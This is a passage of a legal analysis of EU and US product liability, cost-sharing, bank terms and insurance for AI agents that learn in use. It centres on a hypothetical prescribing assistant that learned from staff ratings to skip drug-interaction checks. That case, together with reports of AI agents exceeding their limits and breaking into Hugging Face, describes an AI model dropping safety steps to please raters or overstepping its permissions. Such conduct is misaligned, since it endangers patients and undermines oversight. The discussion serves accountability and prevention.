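The assistant in the refill case is clearly defective, because people are entitled to expect software that approves medicines to check for dangerous interactions every time. A warning that the assistant "may behave unexpectedly" would not help the provider, because under Recital 31 a warning cannot make an otherwise defective product safe. The provider also could not argue that staff misused the rating screen, since it is foreseeable that they would give a fast refill a high rating.

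The patient could argue that the defect was the lesson, which existed at one clinic from 12 March, or the learning process, which turned ratings into instructions without protecting the interaction check and was in every copy of the assistant from the first sale. A sensible lawyer would argue both, because several of the Directive's rules apply differently to each.

Under Recital 30, for example, a court may find a product with an especially high risk, such as a life-sustaining medical device, defective because it comes from the same production series as one already proven defective. If courts extended this to the refill assistant, patients at other clinics could benefit when the defect was in the shared learning process, but hardly when it was a sentence saved at a single clinic.

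Under Article 7(3), the provider's release of a safer version of the assistant does not by itself prove that the earlier version was defective. A court must take a recall into account, but under Recital 34 a recall should not create a presumption of defect.

### Defects that appear after the sale

The provider's most obvious defence is that the assistant was safe when it left the company. Article 11(1)(c) excuses a manufacturer that shows the defect probably didn't exist when the product went on the market. The provider could easily prove this about the lesson with a record that the assistant saved it two months after the first sale.

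Article 11(2) removes the defence if the defect is due to any of the following and the manufacturer still controls it:

- a digital service that the product needs for one of its functions
- software, including updates
- the lack of an update necessary for safety
- a substantial modification

Recital 50 names machine-learning algorithms as a way a defect can arise after the sale. Because the provider wrote the software that saved the lesson and hosted the memory that contained it, the provider cannot use the defence.

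Under Article 4(5), a manufacturer has control of a product if it makes or authorises changes to it, or is merely able to supply updates. The provider therefore can't rely on having left the memory alone. But if the clinic installed the assistant on its own computers, the assistant learned there, and the provider had no part in the change and no way to update the assistant, the provider could use the defence against a claim based on the lesson. The patient would then have to argue that the learning process was already unsafe in January.

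A few providers might deliberately give up control of their systems to avoid liability, but they would also lose the ability to fix security holes, and they would still be liable for a design that was dangerous from the start.

Control also affects which safety standard the court applies. The court normally uses the standard from the day the product went on the market, but if the manufacturer kept control of the product, the court uses the standard from the day that control ended. According to the Bundesregierung's notes, if the manufacturer still had control when the harm happened, the court uses the standard from the date of the harm. The court would then judge the refill assistant by what people were entitled to expect on 2 April. The notes add that a company able to update its product is expected to adapt it to new safety requirements. Recital 51 states that the Directive doesn't oblige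 anyone to supply updates. The provider may still have to pay for harm that an update would have prevented.

### Defects that nobody could have discovered

A manufacturer can also escape liability under the development-risk defence in Article 11(1)(e) by proving that scientific and technical knowledge was not advanced enough for anyone to discover the defect. The test uses the most advanced knowledge accessible at the time, so a manufacturer cannot rely on its own engineers' ignorance of the problem.

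When a defect comes from software under the manufacturer's control, Article 11(2) removes only the defence that the defect arose after the sale. The manufacturer can still argue that the defect was undiscoverable. Product Law Perspective states that manufacturers lose this defence too, which appears to be a mistake.

The refill assistant's provider would lose the argument anyway, because the defect was an English sentence in a memory that the provider could open. The defence would be stronger if many harmless lessons in memory had together made an agent less cautious. But experiments published since 2025 have shown that running an agent with and without its memory can reveal this change. A company that kept control of its agent would also have to consider research published after the sale, because the state of knowledge can be judged over the whole time that the product was under the company's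 control. The defence therefore becomes harder to use for a product that keeps learning as the research advances.

Some patients may not face this defence. Article 18 lets member states keep existing laws that make manufacturers liable even for undiscoverable defects, if they notify the Commission by 9 December 2026. They can also introduce new laws of this kind for particular types of product, but only for reasons such as public health, and they must wait up to six months for the Commission's opinion. Germany plans to keep such a rule for genetically modified organisms. A government could propose one for medical AI that learns in use, which would most help patients harmed by something no single record reveals.

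### Getting the provider's records

The patient knows that they received a dangerous prescription but probably doesn't know about lesson 412. Article 9 helps because it requires the court to order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence it has once the claimant has presented enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible. The prescription, the medical report and the fact that the assistant approved the request within a minute would probably be enough.

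According to Recital 42, disclosure may include documents that the defendant has to create by compiling or classifying what it holds, and Article 9(6) lets courts require evidence in a form that is easy to understand. The patient could therefore ask for a readable history of the assistant's memory instead of several thousand log entries. Disclosure must be necessary and proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets, for example by restricting who sees them.

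The German government expects about 1,000 disclosure requests a year in product liability cases and estimates that each will take a company 40 minutes. That might be enough time to find a toaster's test certificate, but reconstructing what an AI agent had learned by a given time and replaying the request it received could take days.

The disclosure duty also applies only to the defendant. Recital 43 leaves evidence held by third parties to national law, so a patient who sues only the provider can't use Article 9 to obtain the clinic's own records.

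### Presumptions of defect and causation

Article 10 helps patients who still can't prove everything. The table sets out its presumptions, all of which the provider can try to rebut.

| If this is established | The court presumes | In the refill case |
|---|---|---|
| The defendant failed to disclose relevant evidence | Defect | Applies if the provider withholds the memory after an order |
| The product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage | Defect | Depends on which rules applied in April 2027 |
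| An obvious malfunction caused the damage in normal use | Defect | Doubtful, because the approval looked routine |
| The product was defective and the damage is typical of that defect | Causal link | Very likely to apply, since interaction checks exist to prevent this injury |
| Proof is excessively difficult, and a defect or causal link is likely | Whichever the patient cannot prove | More useful for trained weights than for a readable lesson |

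Recital 46 says that the presumption about safety rules should apply when a product lacks the means to log its operation as EU or national law requires. The AI Act's logging duties won't apply to AI in medical devices until August 2028, so a patient injured in April 2027 would have to find a logging requirement in another law. The recital also refers to products that lack the means to log, so it would not clearly cover a provider whose assistant kept good logs if the provider deleted them once the law allowed.

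It's also unclear what happens if a court orders disclosure and the provider no longer has the records. Article 9 covers only evidence that the defendant has, so truthfully saying the records are gone may not count as a failure to disclose. The provider would look much worse if it had deleted them after the patient complained.

The presumption for difficult cases matters most where national courts normally demand a high degree of probability. Recital 48 lists machine learning as a possible source of excessive difficulty, and does not require the claimant to explain an AI system's particular characteristics or how they make the causal link harder to establish. The patient then has to show only that a defect, or its causal role, is "likely", a term the Directive does not define. A replay that attributes 93 per cent of the harmful approvals to the lesson would satisfy any sensible definition.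 The case is harder if the lesson accounted for only a third of them. The recital refers to "a likely cause" rather than the likeliest one, but it would be odd to describe a one-in-three chance as likely.

### When learning restarts the ten-year limit

An injured person normally has three years to sue from when they knew, or should have known, about the damage, the defect and who was liable. Article 17 also sets an outer limit of ten years from the day the product went on the market, or 25 years if an injury was slow to appear. A substantial modification starts a new ten-year period from the time the change actually happens, and under Recital 40 such a modification can result from "the continuous learning of an AI system".

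The Directive takes its test for a substantial change from product safety law. For a high-risk AI system, that should be the AI Act's test, under which a change is not substantial if the provider planned and assessed it in advance. If safety law sets no threshold, the Directive's own test applies. A change is then substantial if it alters the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way that the manufacturer's first risk assessment did not foresee, and also creates a new hazard, changes the existing one or increases the risk. Under both tests, planning for a change can prevent the ten-year liability period from restarting.

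This can be harsh on patients. Suppose the assistant is still in use in March 2036 and learns a dangerous behaviour that injures a patient in February 2037. The patient's right lasts until March 2046 if the new behaviour was a substantial modification, but it expired in January 2037, before the injury, if the provider had planned for that kind of learning. The outcome would therefore depend on what the provider wrote in its 2027 paperwork. Few AI products will last that long, but hospitals keep some software for many years, and ordinary updates don't restart the period.

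Within the ten years, a plan gives the provider much less protection. Article 11(2) lists software separately from substantial modification, so the provider can't defend itself by arguing that the defect arose later, whether or not it planned the change. The plan may even help the patient, because a company that told regulators its assistant might learn to skip slow steps could hardly claim that nobody could have discovered the danger.

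Gradual learning also makes the starting date hard to identify. The audit trail records the exact day of lesson 412, but a lending model that shifts slightly with every monthly retraining may never change substantially on any one day. The patient could also need records that are nearly ten years old, while the AI Act only requires logs to be kept for six months.

The same test helps decide who counts as the manufacturer. Someone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and supplies it or puts it into service is liable as its manufacturer, except for harm from parts they did not affect. As under the AI Act, rating refills should not make the clinic a manufacturer, but enabling the assistant to prescribe new medicines without the provider's permission might.

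### Is a stored lesson only information?

Recital 13 says that information is not a product, and gives the content of e-books and "the mere source code of software" as examples. The provider might therefore argue that lesson 412 is just a sentence, which makes it information, and that nobody can be strictly liable for it.

There is some precedent for this. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice considered an Austrian newspaper column that recommended leaving grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes. A reader followed the advice and suffered a skin reaction. The court held that the wrong advice did not make the newspaper a defective product.

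But the horseradish advice did no harm until a person read the column and decided to try it, whereas the assistant retrieved the refill lesson and acted on it without anyone reading it. Recital 13 describes software as capable of causing damage "through its execution". The Directive also treats digital files that control a machine, such as a design for a 3D printer, as products, and a lesson that steers an agent is more like such a file than like a newspaper column.

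The patient can avoid most of this dispute by claiming that the assistant was defective and using the lesson as evidence of why. Even if a court looked at the lesson separately, the lesson could still count as a component, which Article 4 defines as any tangible or intangible item integrated into a product. The German government accepts in its notes that a component need not be a product in its own right.

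The information argument has a better chance in two other situations. First, a company might sell skill files for other people's agents. A file containing a working program would probably count as software, but one containing only written advice looks more like an e-book, and the seller could argue that. Second, the assistant might tell a patient that two medicines are safe together and leave the patient to decide whether to take them. A court could follow the horseradish case and treat the answer as information. The better view is that software sold to give medical answers is unsafe if it gives dangerous ones, but the Directive doesn't settle the point.

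### What the Directive leaves out

Only individuals can claim, not companies, and only for certain kinds of damage. The table applies these rules to some harms that learned behaviour could cause.

| Harm | Covered? |
|---|---|
| The refill patient's injury, including medical costs and lost income | Yes, with compensation for pain and suffering if national law allows it |
| A medically recognised psychological injury | Yes |
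| Family photos that an agent deletes | Yes, unless the owner can recover them at no cost |
| A freelancer's work files that an agent deletes | No, even if the freelancer also uses them privately |
| Damage to a laptop used for both work and leisure | Yes |
| Damage to equipment that a self-employed doctor uses only for work | No |
| A young applicant's refused loan | No, because discrimination and purely financial loss are not enough |
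| Higher prices that pricing programs have learned to charge | No, because the loss is purely financial |
| A leak of medical records | No, although data protection law may provide a claim |

Many of the best-documented learned policies, such as biased lending and high prices, therefore fall outside the Directive. People can still bring claims under other laws, but they may have to prove fault. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) reports that JPMorgan already leaves customers to bear the losses its AI agent causes, and that the Directive makes sellers of such agents strictly liable for injuries to people but not for lost money.

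Cyberattacks also fall mostly outside product liability. As a company, Hugging Face could not have claimed for the break-in by OpenAI's agents. Stanciuc reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has since suggested a liability framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own.

The Directive is fairly generous to claimants for the damage it covers. It abolishes the old 500-euro deduction from property claims and the ceiling that some countries put on a manufacturer's total liability for injuries. Contracts can't limit what the manufacturer owes the injured person. The provider also can't pay the patient less because the clinic's staff gave the ratings, although it may be able to recover part of the money from others later.

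### National law in Germany and Austria

Member states must have national laws implementing the directive in force by 9 December 2026. Januschewsky (2026) reports in *Neue Produkthaftung* that the German parliament passed its law on 8 October and that the official gazette published it on 27 October. Austria's justice ministry sent a draft to parliament only on 23 October. The consultation ended on 12 November, and by 4 December the government had not introduced a bill.

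The delay could matter to an Austrian patient, because people generally can't enforce a directive against a private company. Courts must interpret existing law in line with the Directive where they can, but they can't rewrite that law. The Austrian draft would cover products supplied after 8 December 2026, but it's uncertain whether a law passed after that date could apply retroactively. Januschewsky, who develops software in Austria, advises other small developers to act as if the new rules already applied.

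The Directive leaves countries little freedom to be stricter or more lenient, but it lets them keep special liability systems that existed in 1985. Germany has one for medicines, and section 21 of the government's bill excludes injuries that result from using an authorised medicine. The patient in the refill case was injured by using such a medicine, so a provider could argue that the new law does not apply. The explanatory notes describe the exclusion as one for medicines that fall under the special system, which suggests that it protects drug manufacturers and not the makers of prescribing software. A court should read it that way, since otherwise software that mishandles medicines would escape strict liability just because a medicine caused the injury.

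### Design defects in the United States

American product liability law comes mostly from state courts. Under a widely used test, a design is defective if a reasonable alternative would have reduced the foreseeable risks and the product was not reasonably safe without it. Courts in some states consider whether the product was as safe as ordinary consumers would expect, either instead of this test or alongside it. The alternative-design test resembles negligence because both involve weighing the danger against the burden of avoiding it.

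Whether software is a product is less settled in the United States than in the EU. In 1991 a federal appeals court rejected a product liability claim by two people who needed liver transplants after relying on an encyclopedia of mushrooms, because the ideas in a book are not a product. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let a mother pursue claims against Character.AI, a chatbot company, over her son's death. The judge treated the app as a product to the extent that the claims concerned its design rather than the ideas it expressed.

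The biggest difference for systems that learn is when the defect arises. American courts generally ask whether a product was defective when the company sold it, and the refill assistant had not yet learned anything dangerous then. The patient would therefore have to argue that the learning process was defective and propose a safer one. A safer process is easy to propose here, because the provider could have blocked every approval that lacked an interaction check result.

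The patient's case would be harder if many harmless lessons had made the assistant less cautious, since there would be no obvious step to block. The patient's lawyer might point to the gentler version of SafeEvolve, which prevented most of the harm in Mao and colleagues' tests with little loss of performance. The provider could fairly reply that those tests involved a different agent and two particular ways of writing skills, so an expert would have to show that a similar safeguard would have worked in the refill assistant.

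## Dividing the cost among developers, deployers, users and insurers

A patient injured by the refill assistant needs only one defendant that can pay. The companies involved then have to settle who ultimately bears the cost. Each company's expected share affects how much care it takes beforehand, so the rules for dividing a loss also influence what assistants learn.

### One payment to the patient, then claims between companies

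Under Article 12 of the European Union's Product Liability Directive, companies that are liable for the same damage are jointly and severally liable, so the injured person can claim the full amount from any of them. Article 14 lets the company that paid recover money from the others, in shares that national law determines.

Suppose the patient's injury costs €500,000, and the provider bought the assistant's memory software from a smaller company. Under the European rule, the patient can sue only the provider and receive the full sum. If a court puts 30 per cent of the responsibility on the software company, the provider can recover €150,000 from it. If that company has gone bankrupt, the provider bears the whole loss. Many American states limit each defendant to its own share for at least some kinds of damages, so there the patient could lose the €150,000 instead. The European rule seems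 fairer because the provider, not the patient, chose the supplier.

The developer of the underlying language model may owe nothing. Under Article 11(1)(f), a component's manufacturer escapes liability if it proves that the defect came from the finished product's design or from the instructions of that product's manufacturer. The provider decided that staff ratings would become lessons, so the developer has a strong argument. That argument would be weaker if tests showed that the model followed stored lessons even when they contradicted the provider's safety instructions.

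If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the patient can also claim against its importer or its authorised representative in the EU. Many AI companies are American, and the AI Act will require foreign providers of high-risk systems to appoint such a representative. A firm that takes the job expecting to handle paperwork could owe a patient €500,000, so it would be wise to ask for an indemnity (a promise to reimburse it) first.

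The clinic is not a manufacturer, so the provider would have to rely on national law to recover anything from it. The provider would normally have to show that the clinic was liable to the patient, for example in negligence. In England, the court then sets a contribution that is just and equitable given each side's responsibility. Replaying the refill request can't show what percentage each side should bear, so the court has to consider what each side knew and controlled.

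Under Article 13, the patient's conduct can reduce the compensation, but a third party's conduct cannot. If the clinic had asked about new medicines and the patient had knowingly left one out, a court might cut the award by 20 per cent, to €400,000.

### When someone who taught the system should pay

A deployer or user who helped teach a system should bear part of the loss only if they could reasonably have acted differently and knew, or should have known, that they were teaching it. The table applies this rule to four hypothetical cases.

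| What happened | Likely result |
|---|---|
| Clinic staff rate fast refills highly without knowing that ratings teach the assistant | The provider bears the loss |
| The provider shows lesson 412 to a clinic manager, who approves it without reading it | The patient can sue both, and the provider can seek a contribution from the clinic |
| A consultancy adds its own refill procedures to the assistant without the provider's agreement and sells the result to clinics | The consultancy may be liable as a manufacturer |
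| A patient tells a health assistant at home to stop mentioning drug interactions, despite a clear warning, and is injured | A court may reduce the patient's compensation |

The consultancy may be liable under Article 8(2) because it substantially modified the assistant outside the provider's control and then sold it. Under Recital 18, a manufacturer doesn't consent to an addition merely by making it technically possible. A provider that leaves the assistant's memory open to outside files therefore hasn't consented to everything people put there.

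The definition of control includes the ability to supply updates, which nearly every provider of cloud software has. On a literal reading, nobody could modify such software outside its provider's control, so Article 8(2) would hardly apply to it. A court should probably ask instead who controlled the particular change.

A modifier isn't liable for defects in parts it did not affect. Someone who repaints a car can easily prove that the work did not affect the brakes, but this is much harder to prove with learned behaviour, because even sound procedures can make an assistant less cautious. The consultancy would have to show that the harmful approval would have been about as likely without its library, most obviously by replaying the request with and without it.

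### The cheapest preventer

The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that the law should generally place the cost of accidents on whoever can avoid them most cheaply. If a company is liable for injuries that would cost it more to prevent than to compensate, it will pay the compensation, even if another company could have prevented the injuries for very little.

The party that can prevent the harm is often not the one that profits most. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 clinics use the refill assistant and each saves €5,000 a year in staff time. The provider charges a fixed fee and controls the memory. Without precautions, each clinic has a 1-in-1,000 chance per year of a €500,000 injury, an expected loss of €500. For €50 per clinic, the provider could block every approval that lacks an interaction check, which would prevent 95 per cent of the injuries.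 A clinic cannot see the memory, so its only option is to pay a pharmacist €600 to recheck a sample of refills, which would prevent 60 per cent.

| Who bears the loss | What happens | Precautions per clinic | Expected injuries per clinic | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient | Neither company acts | €0 | €500 | €500 |
| Clinic | It does nothing, because €600 of checking would save only €300 | €0 | €500 | €500 |
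| Provider | It blocks unchecked approvals | €50 | €25 | €75 |

If the clinics bore the loss, each would accept a cost of €500 to save €5,000, and about one patient a year would be injured. If the provider bore it, about one patient would be injured every 20 years. The provider would probably raise its fee by around €75, so the clinics, which gain a lot from the assistant, would still pay for the safeguard out of their savings.

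The provider can have enough reason to install the block without bearing the whole loss. The block prevents €475 of expected harm, so spending €50 on it makes sense for a provider that bears more than about 11 per cent of the cost of injuries. If the block cost €300, that share would have to be above 63 per cent. If courts always divided losses equally, the provider would therefore have reason to install the block at €50 but not at €300, although it is worth having at either price.

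The economist Ronald Coase pointed out in 1960 that if people could bargain without cost, they would agree on the efficient precaution no matter who was liable. In that case, the clinics could pay the provider to install the block. In practice, a clinic is unlikely to ask for protection against a lesson it does not know about, and the patient takes no part in the negotiations.

A stronger objection to Calabresi's rule is that the party able to prevent the harm at the lowest cost can change. Before anyone notices the shortcut, that party is the provider. Once the provider has sent an urgent warning, it is the clinic, which can prevent the next injury by switching off automatic approvals. Courts would also have to estimate the cost of precautions that nobody took. In addition, a clinic that never paid anything would have less reason to configure the assistant carefully. It therefore makes sense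 for the provider to pay the patient first and then recover money from a clinic that ignored a clear warning.

### How contracts move the loss

Article 15 of the Directive stops companies from limiting what they owe an injured person, but they can still move the cost among themselves. Software contracts often cap the seller's liability at about a year's fees. If the clinic pays €6,000 a year for the assistant and has to compensate the patient for its own negligence, such a cap could leave the clinic to pay €494,000 of the €500,000, even if the provider was mostly to blame.

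An indemnity from the clinic to the provider could do more damage. The provider would pay the patient and then recover the money from the clinic, so as long as the clinic could pay, the provider would have no financial reason to spend €50 on the block. A clinic should refuse to indemnify a provider for a memory that the clinic cannot inspect.

The Directive allows one such transfer. Under Article 12(2), a manufacturer can agree not to seek recourse against a small company that supplied defective software for its product. In the earlier example, the provider would then bear the memory company's €150,000. Recital 54 justifies this as a way to encourage innovation, and the patient can still sue either company. But the memory company has less reason to be careful if its largest customers have promised not to claim from it. A start-up also keeps this protection after it grows, because eligibility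 depends on its size when it first supplied the component.

Some AI companies accept risk by contract. Since 2023, Microsoft, Google and OpenAI have promised to defend many business customers against copyright claims over what their models produce, subject to conditions. These promises don't cover injuries. One likely reason is that a developer can estimate the copyright risk in a model it trained, but the risk of injury from what an assistant learns at a clinic is harder to estimate because it depends partly on how the clinic uses it.

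### Banks and their customers' AI agents

American banks have recently had to decide who pays when a customer's third-party agent misuses the customer's account. JPMorgan executives said on a 13 October earnings call that customers could be liable if an agent using their credentials did something unwanted, according to EconoTimes' *JPMorgan Blocks Some Credential-Sharing Services That Let AI Agents Move Money*. The bank also blocks such agents when it detects them.

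Wells Fargo adopted a similar position in its terms from 24 November. The Korea Daily's *AI Banking Liability* (2026) reports that the bank treats a transaction an agent makes with the customer's credentials or permission as the customer's own. The customer is liable even if the agent misreads an instruction or exceeds its limits, unless consumer protection law provides otherwise, and the bank accepts no duty to check. Citibank's new terms make customers responsible even if someone hacks the agent, according to the Korean news article *씨티은행, AI 에이전트가 해킹당해도 고객 책임…JP모건·PNC 이어 약관 고쳤다* (송, 2026).

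The banks have a reasonable argument, since they neither chose the agent nor control what it learns, but the customer may not control what it learns either. Suppose a customer praises an agent for paying bills quickly, and it learns to stop matching invoices against orders. The agent then pays a fake invoice for $4,000, and the bank's terms leave the loss with the customer. If the developer's terms cap its liability at a year's subscription of $240, the developer pays at most 6 per cent of the loss, even though it designed how the agent learns. The EU's Directive would not help a European customer in the same position, because it does not cover purely financial loss.

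US federal law limits consumers' losses from unauthorised electronic transfers, and a contract cannot waive that protection. But a transfer generally doesn't count as unauthorised if the customer gave the means of access to the person who made it, and Congress wrote that rule in the 1970s with people in mind. A customer whose AI agent was hacked has a better case, because they never gave the hacker access. Citibank's term may be hard to enforce in some of the situations it covers.

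No US federal law fully divides liability among developers, deployers and users, according to *华尔街机构纷纷对外部AI智能体设限* (2026), from the Chinese news service 财联社. The same article reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September that AI labs should not receive immunity. PNC's chief executive, Bill Demchak, wants AI developers to bear responsibility for accidents, the Korea Daily reports. In December, PYMNTS's *California Scrutinizes Bank Terms That Put AI Agent Losses on Customers* (2026) reported that California was examining whether major banks were unfairly shifting losses caused by AI agents to their customers.

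Banks may be able to prevent large losses at the lowest cost, even though developers are better placed to prevent agents from learning bad lessons. Bank of America wants a person to approve money leaving an account (Albu, 2026, *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts*). The German bank Scalable Capital lets AI assistants place trades only with the user's approval and bars them from making payments or withdrawals (Hong, 2026, *‘You don’t want rogue agents’*). These limits protect customers regardless of what the agent has learned.

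### What insurers exclude and what they sell

Many older business insurance policies do not mention AI, so whether they cover it depends on their general wording. Some insurers have begun to exclude it. In January 2026, optional exclusions for generative AI took effect in the standard liability wordings that Verisk supplies to American insurers. The insurer W. R. Berkley had already drafted an "absolute" exclusion that applies to almost any use of AI, for several kinds of professional and management liability insurance.

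Exclusions could leave the clinic without cover even if it has several policies. Its general liability policy might exclude harm caused by AI. Its malpractice policy covers mistakes by clinicians, but the insurer could argue that no clinician made one. A cyber policy typically pays for security breaches and lost data, not for harm from drug interactions. Before the clinic switches on automatic refills, it should ask each insurer in writing whether its policy covers harm from them.

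Other insurers sell policies specifically for AI. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018. In 2025 Armilla began to offer a policy, sold through the Lloyd's of London insurance market, that pays for certain losses if an AI system performs worse than it did in an initial assessment. This cover suits systems that change, provided that it is based on the right measure of performance, which for the clinic would be the share of refills with a completed interaction check.

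### Pricing a system that changes during the year

An insurer usually sets a premium at the start of the year, when the assistant may not yet have learned anything dangerous. Suppose that, among the clinics with an expected loss of €500 a year, 5 per cent have assistants that learn a shortcut at the end of March that makes an injury ten times as likely. If nobody notices, the expected loss at each affected clinic is 0.25 × €500 + 0.75 × €5,000, or €3,875, and the average over all the clinics rises to about €669. If the insurer tests every assistant quarterly and the provider removes the shortcut at the end of June, the average is about €556. Quarterly testing is therefore worthwhile if it costs less than about €113 per clinic per year.

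Real insurers have very little claims data from which to estimate the 5 per cent or the tenfold increase, so they are likely to protect themselves through the terms of the insurance. They can shorten the period of cover, cap total payments, or require the customer to report any material change in the system. Under that reporting condition, the clinic could lose its cover for failing to report a lesson it didn't know the system had learned. A fairer condition would list changes the clinic can see, such as a new model version or new permissions.

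Insurers also worry about many claims arriving together. Shortcuts that assistants learn separately at different clinics tend to produce scattered claims, which insurers handle well. A shared skill library could spread the same shortcut to 1,000 clinics in a day. Insurers therefore have reason to charge more for shared memory, which would give providers a financial incentive to keep clinics' memories separate.

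### Compensation funds and compulsory insurance

Some patients will have nobody to claim from, because the provider is bankrupt or proves that no one could have discovered the defect. For such cases, Article 8(5) of the Directive lets member states use or create compensation schemes, preferably without public money. These schemes are for people injured by defective products, so a patient who could not show a defect might still receive nothing. Countries can also set up broader schemes outside the Directive. New Zealand's accident scheme, which began in 1974, covers many injuries from medical treatment without proof of fault. In return, injured people largely give up the right to sue for compensation.

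A fund would pay patients faster than a lawsuit, but it could weaken providers' incentive to prevent injuries. If every provider paid the same levy, one that spent €50 per clinic on a safeguard would owe the same amount as one that spent nothing. The fund could reduce this problem by charging more to providers with poor safety records and recovering money from those at fault. A fund for AI alone is harder to justify, since a patient injured because a tired pharmacist skipped the same check needs compensation just as much.

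Compulsory insurance deals more directly with companies that cannot pay. A provider with €100,000 in assets can lose no more than that, so it has too little reason to prevent a €500,000 injury. In 2020 the European Parliament called for compulsory insurance for operators of high-risk AI, with compensation of up to €2 million for death or injury. The Directive contains no such duty and only requires the Commission to report on the availability of product liability insurance by December 2030.

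One objection to requiring insurance is that insurers would in effect decide, with very little data, which AI products a company could sell. They might refuse to cover a careful start-up and accept a large company with a worse product. Insured companies may also become careless if their premiums don't depend on their conduct. These objections are serious for AI in general, but weaker for a narrow requirement covering systems that approve medicines without a clinician, where insurers could insist on a few well-understood safeguards.

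British law on self-driving cars offers a possible model. When an insured car causes an accident while driving itself, the insurer pays the victim first and then claims from whoever was responsible. It can also recover money from a policyholder who made prohibited changes to the software or failed to install an update that they knew, or should have known, was critical to safety. Under a similar rule for the refill assistant, the patient would not have to wait for compensation while the provider, the clinic and their insurers argued about who had taught the assistant to skip the check.
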